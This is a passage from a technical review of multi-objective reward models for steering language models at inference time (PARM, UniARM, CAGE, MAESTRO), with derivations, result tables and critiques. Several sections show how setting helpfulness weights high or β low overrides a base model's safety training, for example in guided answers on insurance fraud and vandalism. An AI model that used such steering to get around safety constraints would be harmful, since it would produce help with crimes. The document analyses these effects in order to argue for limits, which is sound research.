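where M₁ and M₂ are learned square matrices, one for each objective. The next table shows a 2-by-2 case, with invented numbers for M₁ and M₂; they appear as W₂ at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Weights (helpful, harmless) | First row of W₂ | Second row of W₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8, 0.4 | −0.1, 0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0 | −0.5, 1 |

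With weights (0.8, 0.2), the 0.4 in the first row makes A₂'s second measurement also affect B₂'s first output direction. Panacea's adapter, SVD-LoRA, has no such cross-connections because it is the special case of PBLoRA in which W₁ and W₂ are both diagonal, with the scaled weights on W₂'s diagonal.

W₂ is linear in the weights, so the adapter at equal weights is exactly halfway between the adapters at the two extremes, as in Panacea. *UniARM* (2026), a later method that reworks this part of PARM, also describes it as a linear combination of parameter subspaces.

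Lin and colleagues set the ranks of both parts to 4. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, PARM then uses 65,584 parameters: 65,536 in the thin matrices, 16 in W₁ and 32 in the linear layer. GenARM with two rank-8 adapters uses 131,072. A third objective would add 16 parameters to PARM and 65,536 to GenARM.

### What the expressiveness theorem establishes

Lin and colleagues also claim that PBLoRA is more expressive than LoRA, and they support this with a theorem. Multiplying a column of B by a row of A gives a matrix the same size as θ₀, and there are r² such pairs. According to the theorem, these r² matrices are linearly independent if B and A both have rank r, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

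To prove that the r² matrices are linearly independent, suppose some combination of them adds up to zero, and group its terms by the column of B that they contain. Each group is one column of B times a combination of A's rows. Because B's columns are independent, each group must be zero, and because A's rows are independent, every coefficient must then be zero. BWA can therefore vary in r² dimensions as W changes (16 at rank 4), whereas LoRA's BA, a sum of only r of these matrices, lies in a space of r dimensions (4 at rank 4).

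The theorem is correct, but the comparison with LoRA treats B and A as fixed, and LoRA's training changes both. For any single weight vector, BW is a matrix of the same shape as B, so an ordinary adapter can use BW in place of B and match PBLoRA exactly. Neither kind of adapter can exceed rank r. More rank might not help much anyway. Hu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 on the same model and found that the two largely shared their most important directions but not the rest, which suggests that the update for a single task has a very low rank.

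The benefit comes when the same B and A must work for every weight vector. In SVD-LoRA, an objective can add only its one rank-1 piece to a matrix, which is probably why Panacea responds weakly to the weights on newer models. In PBLoRA with r₂ = 4, an objective can add a correction of rank up to 4, using any combination of the shared directions.

With two objectives, a trained PARM moves W₂ along a straight line from M₂ to M₁ as the helpfulness weight goes from 0 to 1, even though W₂ lies in a 16-dimensional space. The extra dimensions give training more freedom in where to put the ends of that line.

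### Training on every trade-off

At each step, the training program draws a weight vector at random from the simplex and computes θ(α). It then takes a batch of comparisons for each objective and measures how badly the reward model predicts them, using GenARM's loss. Finally, it multiplies each objective's loss by its weight, adds up the results and updates the adapter to reduce the total. Over many steps, this minimises

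average over α of [α₁ℓ₁(θ(α)) + … + αₖℓₖ(θ(α))]

where ℓᵢ is the loss on objective i's comparisons. Unlike Panacea's reinforcement learning, this requires no text generation. The base model does not have to run at all, which is why PARM can later guide a different one.

Lin and colleagues note that minimising a weighted sum of losses gives a Pareto-optimal solution, and they present the trained PARM as an approximation of the whole set of such solutions. But these losses measure how well the reward model predicts annotators' choices, so Pareto-optimal losses do not guarantee that the guided responses are Pareto-optimal in helpfulness and harmlessness.

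PARM's weighted loss and GenARM's weighted sum of scores can favor different responses. Giving the helpfulness loss a weight of 0.8 and the harmlessness loss a weight of 0.2 has the same effect as pooling the data so that 80% of the labels on each pair concern helpfulness. The prediction that minimizes this loss is the weighted average of the two choice probabilities. Suppose 65% of annotators find response 1 more helpful than response 2, but only 1% find it more harmless. The weighted average is about 52%, which slightly favors response 1. If GenARM's scores match the same choice probabilities, their weighted sum favors response 2, because scores are on a log-odds scale, where 1% is much further from an even split than 65% is.

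| Response 1 against response 2 | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Combined at (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that annotators choose response 1 | 65% | 1% | 52% |
| Difference in Bradley-Terry score | 0.62 | −4.60 | −0.42 |

Averaging the probabilities puts response 1 narrowly ahead, but adding the scores puts response 2 ahead, because nearly everyone agrees about the harm and this makes the score difference large. Under PARM's rule, a harmlessness weight of 0.2 cannot move the average by more than 20 percentage points, however harmful the response is.

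PARM's training is therefore pooling with adjustable proportions, and it has the same weakness. In the earlier example of a dangerous answer A, a careful partial answer B and a refusal C, B would still not come first at any weights if annotators made no mistakes. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice, because annotators do make mistakes, a short training run does not reach the optimum, and the base model also affects the output. An advantage of pooling is that a weight means the same thing for every objective, its share of the vote on each pair, so PARM doesn't need the manual scaling that GenARM did.

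### Guiding the base model

To use PARM, an operator sets the weights, which fixes θ(α) before any text appears. At each step, both models read the text so far, and the program combines their next-token probabilities by the rule introduced earlier

next-token probability ∝ π_base · π_θ(α)^(1/β)

and picks the next token from the result. Suppose a user has asked for something questionable and only two tokens are plausible, one that opens an answer and one that opens a refusal. The base model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and β is 1.

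| Weights favour | PARM's probabilities | Products | Final probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.12, 0.32 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Helpfulness | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.42, 0.12 | 0.78, 0.22 |

The base model is the same in every row. With β at 0.5, the rule squares PARM's probabilities, which raises the chance of a refusal in the first row from 73% to 91%. Early tokens matter most because both models base later predictions on the tokens already chosen, and text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

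PARM would change the final probabilities even if it had learned nothing about preferences. It starts as a copy of a language model, and if that is also the base model, an untrained PARM would give the same 0.6 and 0.4 as the base model. The final probabilities would then be 0.69 and 0.31, which are more concentrated. GenARM has the same property when its weights sum to 1, so comparisons between the two are fair in this respect, but comparisons with an unguided base model partly measure this concentration.

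The rule multiplies probabilities token by token, so the two models must share a vocabulary. The operator also needs the base model's probabilities at each step, though not its parameters. The rule therefore cannot guide a hosted model that returns only finished text.

### Experiments with two and three objectives

The main experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset in which each pair of answers has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Lin and colleagues trained PARM on 8,000 pairs and tested it on 1,500 prompts, using 11 weight vectors in steps of 0.1. Two existing reward models that were not used for guidance scored the responses. Both PARM and the base model it guided started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model built on LLaMA. Lin and colleagues also used the same trained PARM to guide Alpaca-65B.

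The third test added humour as an objective and used 10,000 training samples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. PARM started from TinyLLaMA, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, and guided LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. MOD, a competing method, trains a separate language model for each objective and combines their outputs at each token. A variant trains small models this way and uses them to guide a large one.

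| Test | Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objectives, 7B guiding 7B | PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 |
| | GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| | MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| | Rewarded Soups | 69.79 | 1.40 |
| Two objectives, 7B guiding 65B | PARM | 121.73 | 3.46 |
| | GenARM | 114.76 | 1.81 |
| | MOD variant | 96.57 | 2.94 |
| Three objectives, 1.1B guiding 7B | PARM | 82.12 | 1.42 |
| | GenARM | 44.38 | 0.93 |
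| | MOD variant | 42.92 | 0.92 |

Rewarded Soups and MOD trained the 7-billion-parameter language model itself instead of guiding it with a reward model. PARM came first on both measures in every test. Its points were also spread more evenly along the front than GenARM's, which bunched together and left gaps.

In the first test, PARM's mean inner product was more than three times as high as GenARM's. The scales of the two rewards probably account for some of this gap. Harmlessness scores ran from about −15 to 10 and helpfulness scores from about −2 to 6, so the weighted sum depends mostly on how harmless the responses are. A method therefore scores better on this measure if its responses become cautious at moderate harmlessness weights than if they do so only at higher harmlessness weights.

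GenARM was at a disadvantage here because Lin and colleagues used the same training settings for both of its reward models and never gave harmlessness a coefficient above 1, whereas Xu and colleagues had gone up to 5. They also trained PARM for two passes through the data and each GenARM model for one. Someone who wants a method that works without tuning may reasonably prefer PARM on this evidence, but it doesn't show that separate training held GenARM back. The ranking is also not settled. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) re-ran both methods from their published code in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, and GenARM was slightly ahead with the 7B base model and clearly ahead with the 65B one.

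In the three-objective test, PARM's hypervolume was 85% higher than GenARM's. Unequal training cannot explain the gap, because every method had one pass through the data. Points only 23% further from the reference point on each axis would produce that gap, because volume grows with the cube of its sides. The test also provides little evidence about balancing all three objectives at once, since 30 of its 36 weight vectors give at least one objective no weight.

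The 65-billion-parameter test is the best argument for guiding a frozen model. In a talk on the method, Lin said that fine-tuning a model of that size might take, for example, eight A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. PARM trained only a 7-billion-parameter model, before the larger one was involved. Its lead over GenARM in hypervolume was smaller with the larger model, at 6% compared with 14% in the 7B test. Still, the weights that steered the small model also steered the large one, which an adapter trained inside a language model can't offer.

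### Which parts of the design helped

To find out what the new adapter contributes, Lin and colleagues put three versions into PARM and repeated the first test. They chose ranks that gave all three about the same number of parameters.

| Reward model | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|
| GenARM, two separate models | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| PARM with SVD-LoRA, rank 8 | 101.81 | 1.62 |
| PARM with PBLoRA, no shared part | 104.42 | 2.38 |
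| PARM with PBLoRA, half of the rank shared | 113.38 | 2.59 |

Replacing two separate models with a single conditioned one raises the mean inner product the most, by about 0.8, even with Panacea's simpler adapter. Allowing the full mixing matrix adds nearly as much. Those two changes raise hypervolume by only about 2.5 points each, and most of the hypervolume gain comes from reserving part of the adapter for what the objectives have in common. That fits the analysis of the theorem, since the shared part adds no flexibility across weight vectors. The results improve even though splitting the adapter reduces the number of dimensions W can use from 64 to 32.

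Lin and colleagues report one figure per version, with no repeat runs, so a gap of 2.5 points could be chance. Some of the difference between GenARM and the first version of PARM may also come from the second pass through the data. The SVD-LoRA version's result doesn't show how Panacea would perform, because Panacea puts the same adapter into the language model itself rather than into a reward model.

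### How much faster one reward model is

Lin and colleagues describe PARM as k times faster than GenARM at inference, where k is the number of objectives. In the three-objective test, PARM took 38.96 seconds to generate 512 tokens and GenARM took 48.39, so PARM was 1.24 times as fast, well short of three times.

The claim is accurate only for the reward models. Both methods also run the base model, which is usually most of the work. GenARM's two extra reward models added 9.43 seconds, or about 4.7 seconds each, so running the base model must have taken around 34 seconds. Comparing parameter counts gives a similar result. For each token, GenARM runs one 7-billion-parameter model and three 1.1-billion-parameter models. That is 10.3 billion parameters in total, 1.27 times PARM's 8.1 billion.

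PARM saves more time when the reward model is as large as the base model. With two objectives and 7-billion-parameter models throughout, GenARM runs three models per token and PARM runs two. Chen and colleagues measured 22.3 seconds per prompt for GenARM and 14.3 for PARM, a ratio of 1.56. With a 65-billion-parameter base model and two objectives, the ratio estimated from parameter counts is only about 1.1. Unless there are many objectives, PARM saves the least time where a small reward model is most attractive. PARM does reduce trained parameters k-fold, from 4.59 million to 1.53 million in the three-objective test.

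### When harmlessness has no weight

Lin and colleagues illustrate the steering with a user who asks for help with insurance fraud. With all the weight on harmlessness, the guided model refused and pointed to the legal consequences. At equal weights, it mostly recommended accurate claims and legal advice. With all the weight on helpfulness, it assisted with the fraud and encouraged the user to be creative.

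In one sense, the system worked as designed, because the weight vector put helpfulness above everything else and the output matched it. The response would be a success under a measure such as mean inner product. The range of weights an operator allows is therefore a safety decision, separate from the choice of any particular weight vector.

Requiring a minimum weight on harmlessness is an obvious precaution, but the minimum is hard to choose because one that works for one request may be too low for another. Equal weights were enough to produce mostly lawful advice on the fraud question. On a request about publicly humiliating someone, a harmlessness weight of 0.4 still produced a full answer, and at 0.7 the response advised against the idea and then gave examples anyway. Lin and colleagues chose these single responses as illustrations and did not measure how often harmful answers appear at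 each weight.

Zhong and colleagues had advised deployers of Panacea to restrict its most helpful settings to certain users. The PARM paper gives no such advice and says in its impact statement that no consequence needs highlighting. Control over the trade-off also makes the method interesting to people outside machine learning. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), for example, proposes using PARM's conditioning in group deliberation.

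Whoever sets limits on the weights would also have to limit β. Suppose a base model starts to answer a dangerous request only 1% of the time, and PARM, with all its weight on helpfulness, gives 0.9 to answering and 0.1 to refusing. At β = 1, the chance of an answer rises to 8%, so the base model's safety training still mostly holds. At β = 0.5 the chance is 45%, and at β = 0.25 it is over 98%.

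## How UniARM adjusts shared features to fit the weights

PARM reserves half of its adapter for what the objectives have in common and lets the weights control the other half. In February 2026, Hongyan Xie and colleagues at Beihang University and China Telecom argued in *UniARM* that this division doesn't work as intended. Their reward model, also called UniARM, uses the same parts for every objective. It computes the same features (the numbers that a layer of the network passes on) for every weight vector, and the weights only turn those features up or down.

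### The evidence for entanglement

Xie and colleagues say that PARM suffers from feature entanglement. PARM's training doesn't force the shared part to learn only what the objectives have in common, or each objective's matrix to learn only what is specific to that objective. If the shared part learns to refuse, for example, even the most helpful setting keeps some of that tendency. If the objectives' matrices overlap, changing one weight affects both objectives.

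The UniARM paper cites *Separating Shared and Domain-Specific LoRAs for Multi-Domain Learning* (Takama, Ding and colleagues, 2025) for this. That study, on recognizing human actions in video, raised the possibility of entanglement, then forced the shared and domain-specific adapters into separate subspaces. In one network layout, accuracy on the three datasets changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. In another, it fell on all three, by 2.7 points on the largest dataset. If entanglement had been hurting accuracy much, removing it should have helped more.

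Xie and colleagues' evidence consists of PARM's and UniARM's responses to two prompts, each at 11 weight vectors. In one prompt, a user asks how to vandalise a classroom. When the helpfulness weight falls from 0.6 to 0.5, PARM's helpfulness score rises from 3.75 to 11.13 and its harmlessness score falls from −33.75 to −36.25, so both move the wrong way. Across both prompts and objectives, PARM's scores move the wrong way at 14 of 40 steps and UniARM's at 5 of 40, ignoring differences of 0.01.

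This shows that PARM's control was erratic on two prompts, but not why. Xie and colleagues did not examine what each part of the network had learned, so entanglement remains a plausible inference from the scores. A single response per setting is also a noisy measure. Karouzos and Aletras use a better test of control, averaging the scores over all test prompts before counting reversals.

### From a description to a scale and a shift

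UniARM's adapter is called MoSLoRA (preference-modulated and shared low-rank adaptation). Each objective starts as a one-sentence description; the one for humour asks for cheerful and amusing responses. The reward model's embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, converts each description into a vector oᵢ, and the weights mix these vectors:

o′ = α₁o₁ + α₂o₂

Meanwhile, the layer computes its shared features from its input h, using the frozen matrix and a shared adapter like PARM's:

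h′ = (W_base + B₁W₁A₁)h

The mixed description then produces two more vectors, a scale adjustment γ and a shift η:

γ = B₂W_γA₂o′ and η = B₂W_ηA₂o′

adjusted features = (1 + γ) ⊙ h′ + η

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so each feature gets its own scale and shift. Perez, Strub and colleagues introduced this technique in *FiLM* (2017) for answering questions about images, and it halved the best previous error rate on the CLEVR test.

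Suppose a layer has two features with shared values of 2 and 1. With invented scales and shifts, the weights change these values as follows.

| Weights (helpful, harmless) | Scales | Shifts | Adjusted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.2 | 3.00, 0.70 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.3, 0.8 | 0.08, 0.16 | 2.68, 0.96 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0, 1.25 | 0.2, 0.1 | 2.20, 1.35 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5, 2.0 | 0.4, 0 | 1.40, 2.00 |

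Once an operator has chosen the weights, the scales and shifts are fixed numbers, and the program can merge them into the reward model's frozen matrix:

merged matrix = diag(1 + γ)(W_base + B₁W₁A₁)

At (0.8, 0.2), this multiplies the matrix's first row by 1.3 and its second by 0.8. The shift becomes the layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output. The result is an ordinary layer of the original size, so UniARM runs as fast as PARM.

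UniARM's mixed description, scales and shifts are all linear in the weights, so the merged layer at equal weights is exactly halfway between the layers at the two extremes. This makes the design closer to PARM's linear mixing of parameters than Xie and colleagues' contrast suggests. The two designs differ in the type of correction, because the part of PARM's adapter that depends on the weights has a rank of at most 4, whereas rescaling rows in UniARM can change the matrix in every direction. But the weights in UniARM cannot combine features into new ones, so the shared part has to supply every feature that any objective needs.

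The wording of the descriptions probably matters less than it seems to, because A₂ only ever multiplies the same two or three description vectors. In principle, training could produce the same scales and shifts from almost any distinct vectors. The wording might help if someone added an objective after training, but Xie and colleagues did not test that.

### What the global loss adds

UniARM keeps PARM's weighted sum of separate losses and adds a global loss. Existing reward models score both responses in a pair, and the program labels the one with the higher weighted sum as better overall. Training then minimises

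α₁ℓ(D₁) + … + αₖℓ(Dₖ) + λℓ(D_α)

where Dᵢ holds the labels for objective i, D_α holds the overall labels and λ sets the global loss's influence. Xie and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for two objectives and 0.2 for three.

UniARM describes the new term as a regulariser that smooths training, but the term also lets the careful partial answer B from the earlier example come first. PARM's loss alone does not do this if the labels contain no mistakes. At equal weights, the separate losses pull equally towards the dangerous answer A, which is more helpful, and B, which is more harmless. The overall label goes to B, whose weighted sum is 0.6 against 0.5 for A. With λ at 0.5, the best prediction gives B a (0.5 + 0.5)/1.5, or 67%, chance of being preferred over A, and the same calculation puts B ahead of the refusal C. B now comes first whenever the helpfulness weight is between 0.375 and 0.625, which is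 exactly the range where its weighted sum is highest.

This depends on the objectives having comparable scales. In the classroom example, harmlessness scores ranged from about −44 to 18 and helpfulness scores from about −6 to 14. Xie and colleagues mention no rescaling, and without it harmlessness will determine most of the overall labels at equal weights. The reward models that supply these labels also appear to be used to score the finished responses, so UniARM may have learned some of their quirks, which would raise its scores without improving its responses.

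### Results and ablation

The two-objective tests follow PARM's, with the same dataset and Alpaca models and 11 weight vectors. In the three-objective test, a 7-billion-parameter reward model guides a 13-billion-parameter model, both from the Tulu 2 family, on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

| Test | Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objectives, 7B guiding 7B | UniARM | 129.16 | 3.58 |
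| | PARM | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| | GenARM | 97.68 | 1.78 |
| Two objectives, 7B guiding 65B | UniARM | 131.81 | 3.76 |
| | PARM | 120.85 | 3.52 |
| | GenARM | 111.72 | 1.99 |
| Three objectives, 7B guiding 13B | UniARM | 125.62 | 1.34 |
| | PARM | 119.16 | 1.21 |
| | GenARM | 97.37 | 1.07 |

UniARM's lead over PARM is largest in the 7B test, at 18.5% in hypervolume and 30.2% in mean inner product. With the 65B base model it shrinks to 9.1% and 6.8%.

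We can learn little from the Tulu test about guiding a larger model, because β was 0.1, which raises the reward model's probabilities to the tenth power. Suppose the base model makes token A 9 times as likely as token B, while the reward model makes B only 1.3 times as likely as A. B still ends up more likely, since 1.3 to the tenth power is about 14. The responses therefore mostly reflect what the small model would write.

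Xie and colleagues also separated the effects of the architecture and the global loss, using the 7B test.

| Reward model's adapter | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|
| PARM's adapter | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| MoSLoRA without the shared part or global loss | 99.52 | 2.20 |
| MoSLoRA without the global loss | 123.53 | 3.23 |
| Full MoSLoRA | 129.16 | 3.58 |

The new adapter accounts for 72% of the gain in hypervolume and 58% of the gain in mean inner product. The global loss accounts for the rest. Scales and shifts alone do worse than PARM, as expected if the weights can only adjust features that the shared part provides.

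Training PARM's adapter with the global loss too would have been useful, since that may be an easier way to get part of the benefit. The source of the labels for the separate losses is also unclear. Xie and colleagues say the labels come from the reward models when they describe the method, but mention the dataset's own labels when they describe the experiment. If UniARM learned from one set and PARM from the other, some of the gain credited to the adapter comes from the labels.

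A wider front also allows more harmful answers. With all the weight on helpfulness, UniARM's answer about the classroom included advice on not getting caught and scored −44.25 on harmlessness, while PARM's scored −34.50. An operator who adopts the more responsive model therefore has more reason to limit the weights.

### The same baselines in two papers

Xie and colleagues re-ran the methods that Lin and colleagues had tested in the PARM paper. The two papers' figures for the 7B test should be close, and most are.

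| Method | Hypervolume, Lin and colleagues | Hypervolume, Xie and colleagues | Mean inner product, Lin and colleagues | Mean inner product, Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.79 | 68.54 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 89.96 | 88.73 | 2.15 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 97.68 | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 108.95 | 2.59 | 2.75 |

The exception is GenARM's mean inner product, which more than doubles. PARM's lead over GenARM on this measure falls from 1.79 to 0.97.

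The two papers list the same training settings for GenARM, but Lin and colleagues allowed responses of up to 1,024 tokens, while Xie and colleagues capped them at 512. The shorter limit could explain why the other three methods gained about 0.2 each. It is unlikely to explain GenARM's gain of 0.98, because GenARM gained only 0.18 with the 65B base model. Chance differences between training runs are another possible explanation, and neither paper reports repeat runs.

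PARM beats GenARM in both papers, but the size of its lead in mean inner product is unreliable. The size of UniARM's lead over PARM, 0.83, is also unreliable because it is smaller than the change in GenARM's figure between the papers. UniARM's lead in hypervolume is more reliable because it is about 20 points, while no baseline's hypervolume differs by more than 4.5 between the papers. UniARM is still 14% ahead when compared with the higher hypervolume that Lin and colleagues reported for PARM.

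Neither team states its reference point for hypervolume, but their results for Rewarded Soups and MOD agree closely, which suggests that they used the same one. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, put the reference point slightly below the worst score of any method they compare, so adding one bad method can change every method's hypervolume. Karouzos and Aletras fix it at a raw score of −9 on both objectives in their safety test, so the answers about vandalism that scored below −30 on harmlessness would get no credit.

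### Settling the conflict as a game

Chen and colleagues, whose re-run put GenARM ahead of PARM, took the opposite approach to UniARM. Their method, CAGE (common-agency games for alignment), keeps GenARM's separate reward models and changes how their scores are combined. It uses the economic model of common agency, in which several principals each offer payments to influence one agent. In CAGE, the objectives are the principals and the frozen base model is the agent.

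At each step, CAGE considers the base model's 50 most likely next tokens. Objective j's reward for a token, qⱼ, is the log-probability that its reward model gives the token minus the base model's. The objective offers an incentive yⱼ for the token, which can be anything from zero up to its weighted reward wⱼqⱼ. The incentives together determine the next token:

next-token probability ∝ π_base · exp((y₁ + y₂ + …)/τ)

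The constant τ plays the same role as β, so a small value means strong guidance. Each objective's payoff is the average of wⱼqⱼ − yⱼ over the tokens, weighted by these probabilities. A larger incentive makes a favoured token more likely but lowers the payoff when the model picks it. A solver finds the best incentives for each objective while holding the other objectives' incentives fixed, and repeats this until the incentives stop changing.

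Suppose the base model is equally likely to begin an answer or a refusal. The helpfulness reward is 1 for the answer and 0 for the refusal, the harmlessness reward is the reverse, the weights are (0.6, 0.4) and τ is 0.1. Adding the weighted rewards directly would give the answer an 88% chance. In the game, the incentive for helpfulness is 0.31 instead of the full 0.6, and the incentive for harmlessness is 0.25 instead of 0.4, so the answer's chance is only 65%. But the payments are a modelling device, and it isn't obvious why the incentives should be reduced when nobody actually pays them.

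Chen and colleagues present a theorem that the outcome maximises the weighted sum of rewards minus two penalties, one for moving away from the base model and one for making any token much less likely. But the proof treats as constant a term that varies with the probabilities. In the example above, the theorem's formula would leave the answer's chance at 50%, but the game does not.

In the test with Alpaca-7B, CAGE had a hypervolume of 261.26 and a mean inner product of 0.795. MOD, the best of the other methods, had 114.05 and 0.513. With the 65B base model, CAGE's hypervolume was 36% higher than GenARM's. These results may owe more to strong guidance than to the game. CAGE divided the incentives by a τ of 0.1, while the GenARM baseline added its weighted log-probabilities without dividing them, as if β were 1. Raising τ from 0.2 to 0.4 cut CAGE's hypervolume from 271 to 219. Chen and colleagues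 did not test a plain weighted sum at the same τ, which would have isolated the game's contribution.

With three objectives, CAGE's advantage over GenARM nearly disappeared. CAGE's hypervolume was 7.26 and GenARM's was 7.17. GenARM did better when the trade-off was only between harmlessness and humour.

A variant called CAGE+ is relevant to the dispute about PARM's design. It uses a trained PARM's rewards only at the two extreme weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and combines them through the game. Its hypervolume was 176.60, compared with 102.64 for PARM used normally. If stronger guidance doesn't explain the gap, PARM's intermediate settings waste some of what it has learned at the extremes, which would fit Xie and colleagues' criticism. Chen and colleagues did not test UniARM.

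CAGE is also slow because its game solver has to run for every token. It took 67 seconds per prompt, three times as long as GenARM and nearly five times as long as PARM. Someone still has to supply the weights, which cap each objective's influence. Chen and colleagues warn that badly or maliciously chosen weights could amplify undesirable behaviour, and that people could use this kind of steering to get around safety constraints.

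## How MAESTRO chooses which weight vectors to train on

Developers train a conditioned model on many weight vectors and have to decide how often to use each one. Most fix these frequencies before training, as PARM and Panacea do. Lee and colleagues argue that fixed frequencies leave some trade-offs undertrained, because nobody knows beforehand which ones will be hard. In October 2026 they introduced MAESTRO (multi-objective alignment via end-to-end steering and robust optimization), which changes the frequencies as the model learns.

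### Corners, centre or an even spread

Researchers often draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per objective. With parameters a₁, a₂ and so on, the probability density at a weight vector is proportional to

w₁^(a₁ − 1) · w₂^(a₂ − 1) · …

With three objectives, each draw is a point on a triangular simplex. If every parameter is 1, the points cover the triangle evenly. Values below 1 concentrate the points near the corners and edges, while values above 1 concentrate them around the centre, more tightly as the parameters grow. Unequal parameters shift the points towards the objectives with larger parameters, because the average weight on an objective is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. For example, with two objectives, parameters of (4, 1) give the first an average weight of 0.8.

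| Parameters, two objectives | Draws with at least 0.9 on one objective | Draws with both weights between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 41% | 13% |
| (1, 1) | 20% | 20% |
| (5, 5) | 0.2% | 47% |

The choice matters a lot for models that receive the weights in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues got the best results from MO-ODPO with both parameters at 1 on dialogue and at 0.7 on summarisation. Lower parameters on dialogue produced the model that could not balance helpfulness with harmlessness, and higher parameters on summarisation bunched the responses around a single trade-off. *CLP* (2024), the paper on Conditional Language Policy, compared 0.3, 0.5 and 1 on summarisation and found that lower values could make a model easier to steer but gave a slightly worse front.

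Lee and colleagues found a similar split with LLaMA-2-7B. Sampling weights mostly near the centre, with parameters of (5, 5), worked well for harmlessness against helpfulness but collapsed the front for humour against helpfulness. Parameters of (0.5, 0.5) restored the front.

Part of the reason may be how much the objectives conflict, because the weights matter only for pairs of responses that the objectives rank in opposite ways. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the reward models for those two objectives ranked 74% of pairs in opposite ways, while the ones for humour and helpfulness did so for 62%. When objectives agree more often, moderate weights tend to favour the same responses, so training near the centre does less to teach the model to distinguish between weight vectors.

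### An adversary that moves the spread

MAESTRO's prompts open with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. Training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise the weighted sum of rewards at the weights in the prompt. The new part is an adversary, a small program that adjusts the Dirichlet parameters against the model. The overall objective is

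max over θ, min over a: average of J_w(θ) for w drawn from Dir(a)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, a for the Dirichlet parameters and J_w(θ) for the model's average weighted sum of rewards at weights w. The adversary searches for the distribution of weights on which the model's average weighted sum is lowest, and training raises the model's rewards on that distribution.

Training for the worst case can produce a different model from training for the average. Suppose 90% of the weight vectors drawn are easy and 10% are hard. One model scores 2.0 on the easy ones and 1.0 on the hard ones, an average of 1.9. Another scores 2.5 and 0.5, an average of 2.3. Training for the average favours the second model, while training for the worst case favours the first. This example assumes that improving at some weights makes a model worse at others. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that if one model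 could do its best at every weight vector, it would be optimal under any fixed spread of weights. The adversary can therefore help only where limited capacity or imperfect training prevents the model from doing so.

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The program draws eight weight vectors from the current Dirichlet distribution, attaches each to a different user prompt and generates a response.
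2. It gives each response a payoff R, which measures how well the response did at its own weights.
3. For each objective i, it computes gᵢ, the average over responses of (R − mean R) × (log wᵢ − expected log wᵢ). This is positive if responses did better than usual when objective i had more weight than usual.
4. It updates each Dirichlet parameter by multiplication: new aᵢ = aᵢ · exp(−η gᵢ). The step size η is 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three.
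5. It draws weights for 64 prompts from the updated distribution, and PPO trains the model on its responses to them.

The parameters start at 1, so with two objectives the expected log of each weight is −1. Suppose, for simplicity, there are only two responses. One has weights (0.8, 0.2) and a payoff of 0.7, and the other has weights (0.2, 0.8) and a payoff of 0.3. Then g₁ is 0.139 and g₂ is −0.139, so the parameters become 0.986 and 1.014. The average weight on the second objective, where the model did worse, rises from 0.500 to 0.507. Small steps make sense because eight responses are a noisy sample.

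Lee and colleagues keep every Dirichlet parameter between 0.001 and 100. Even at (100, 100), the weight on an objective ranges from about 0.43 to 0.57, so training at that setting covers a range of weight vectors instead of just one. With two objectives, a single Dirichlet distribution can concentrate an objective's weight around one value or near both 0 and 1, but it cannot concentrate it around both 0.3 and 0.7 while avoiding the values between them. *Data-Driven Preference Sampling for Pareto Front Learning* (2024), which describes an earlier method from outside language modelling, uses a mixture of Dirichlet distributions that can do this and updates it during training.

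### What "served worst" measures

The adversary moves training towards weights with low payoffs. A payoff may be low because the model has had too little training at those weights, in which case more training will help. It may also be low because the rewards there are low whatever the model does, for instance when the humour scorer gives lower numbers than the helpfulness scorer.

*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) describes the same problem in another setting, where an adversary rewarded for an agent's failures has an incentive to set impossible tasks. The usual remedy is to use regret, the gap between what a model achieves and the best it could have achieved. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example with two data sources, one of them noisy. Minimising the worst-case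 error concentrates training on the noisy source and leaves a regret of 0.21, while minimising the largest regret reduces it to 0.03. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) makes the same correction for groups that have different tests on record, since a group with fewer tests is harder to predict even for the best model.

MAESTRO uses ranks instead of regret. For each objective, the program compares a response's reward with those of the other seven in the batch. It puts each difference through the S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry formula and averages the results, which gives roughly the share of the other responses that this one beats. The payoff R is the weighted sum of these shares. In each comparison, the two responses' scores add up to 1, so the average share on every objective is exactly 0.5. An objective whose rewards are around −3 therefore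 has the same average share as one whose rewards are around 2, and the adversary can't raise the average payoff by putting more weight on the objective with higher rewards.

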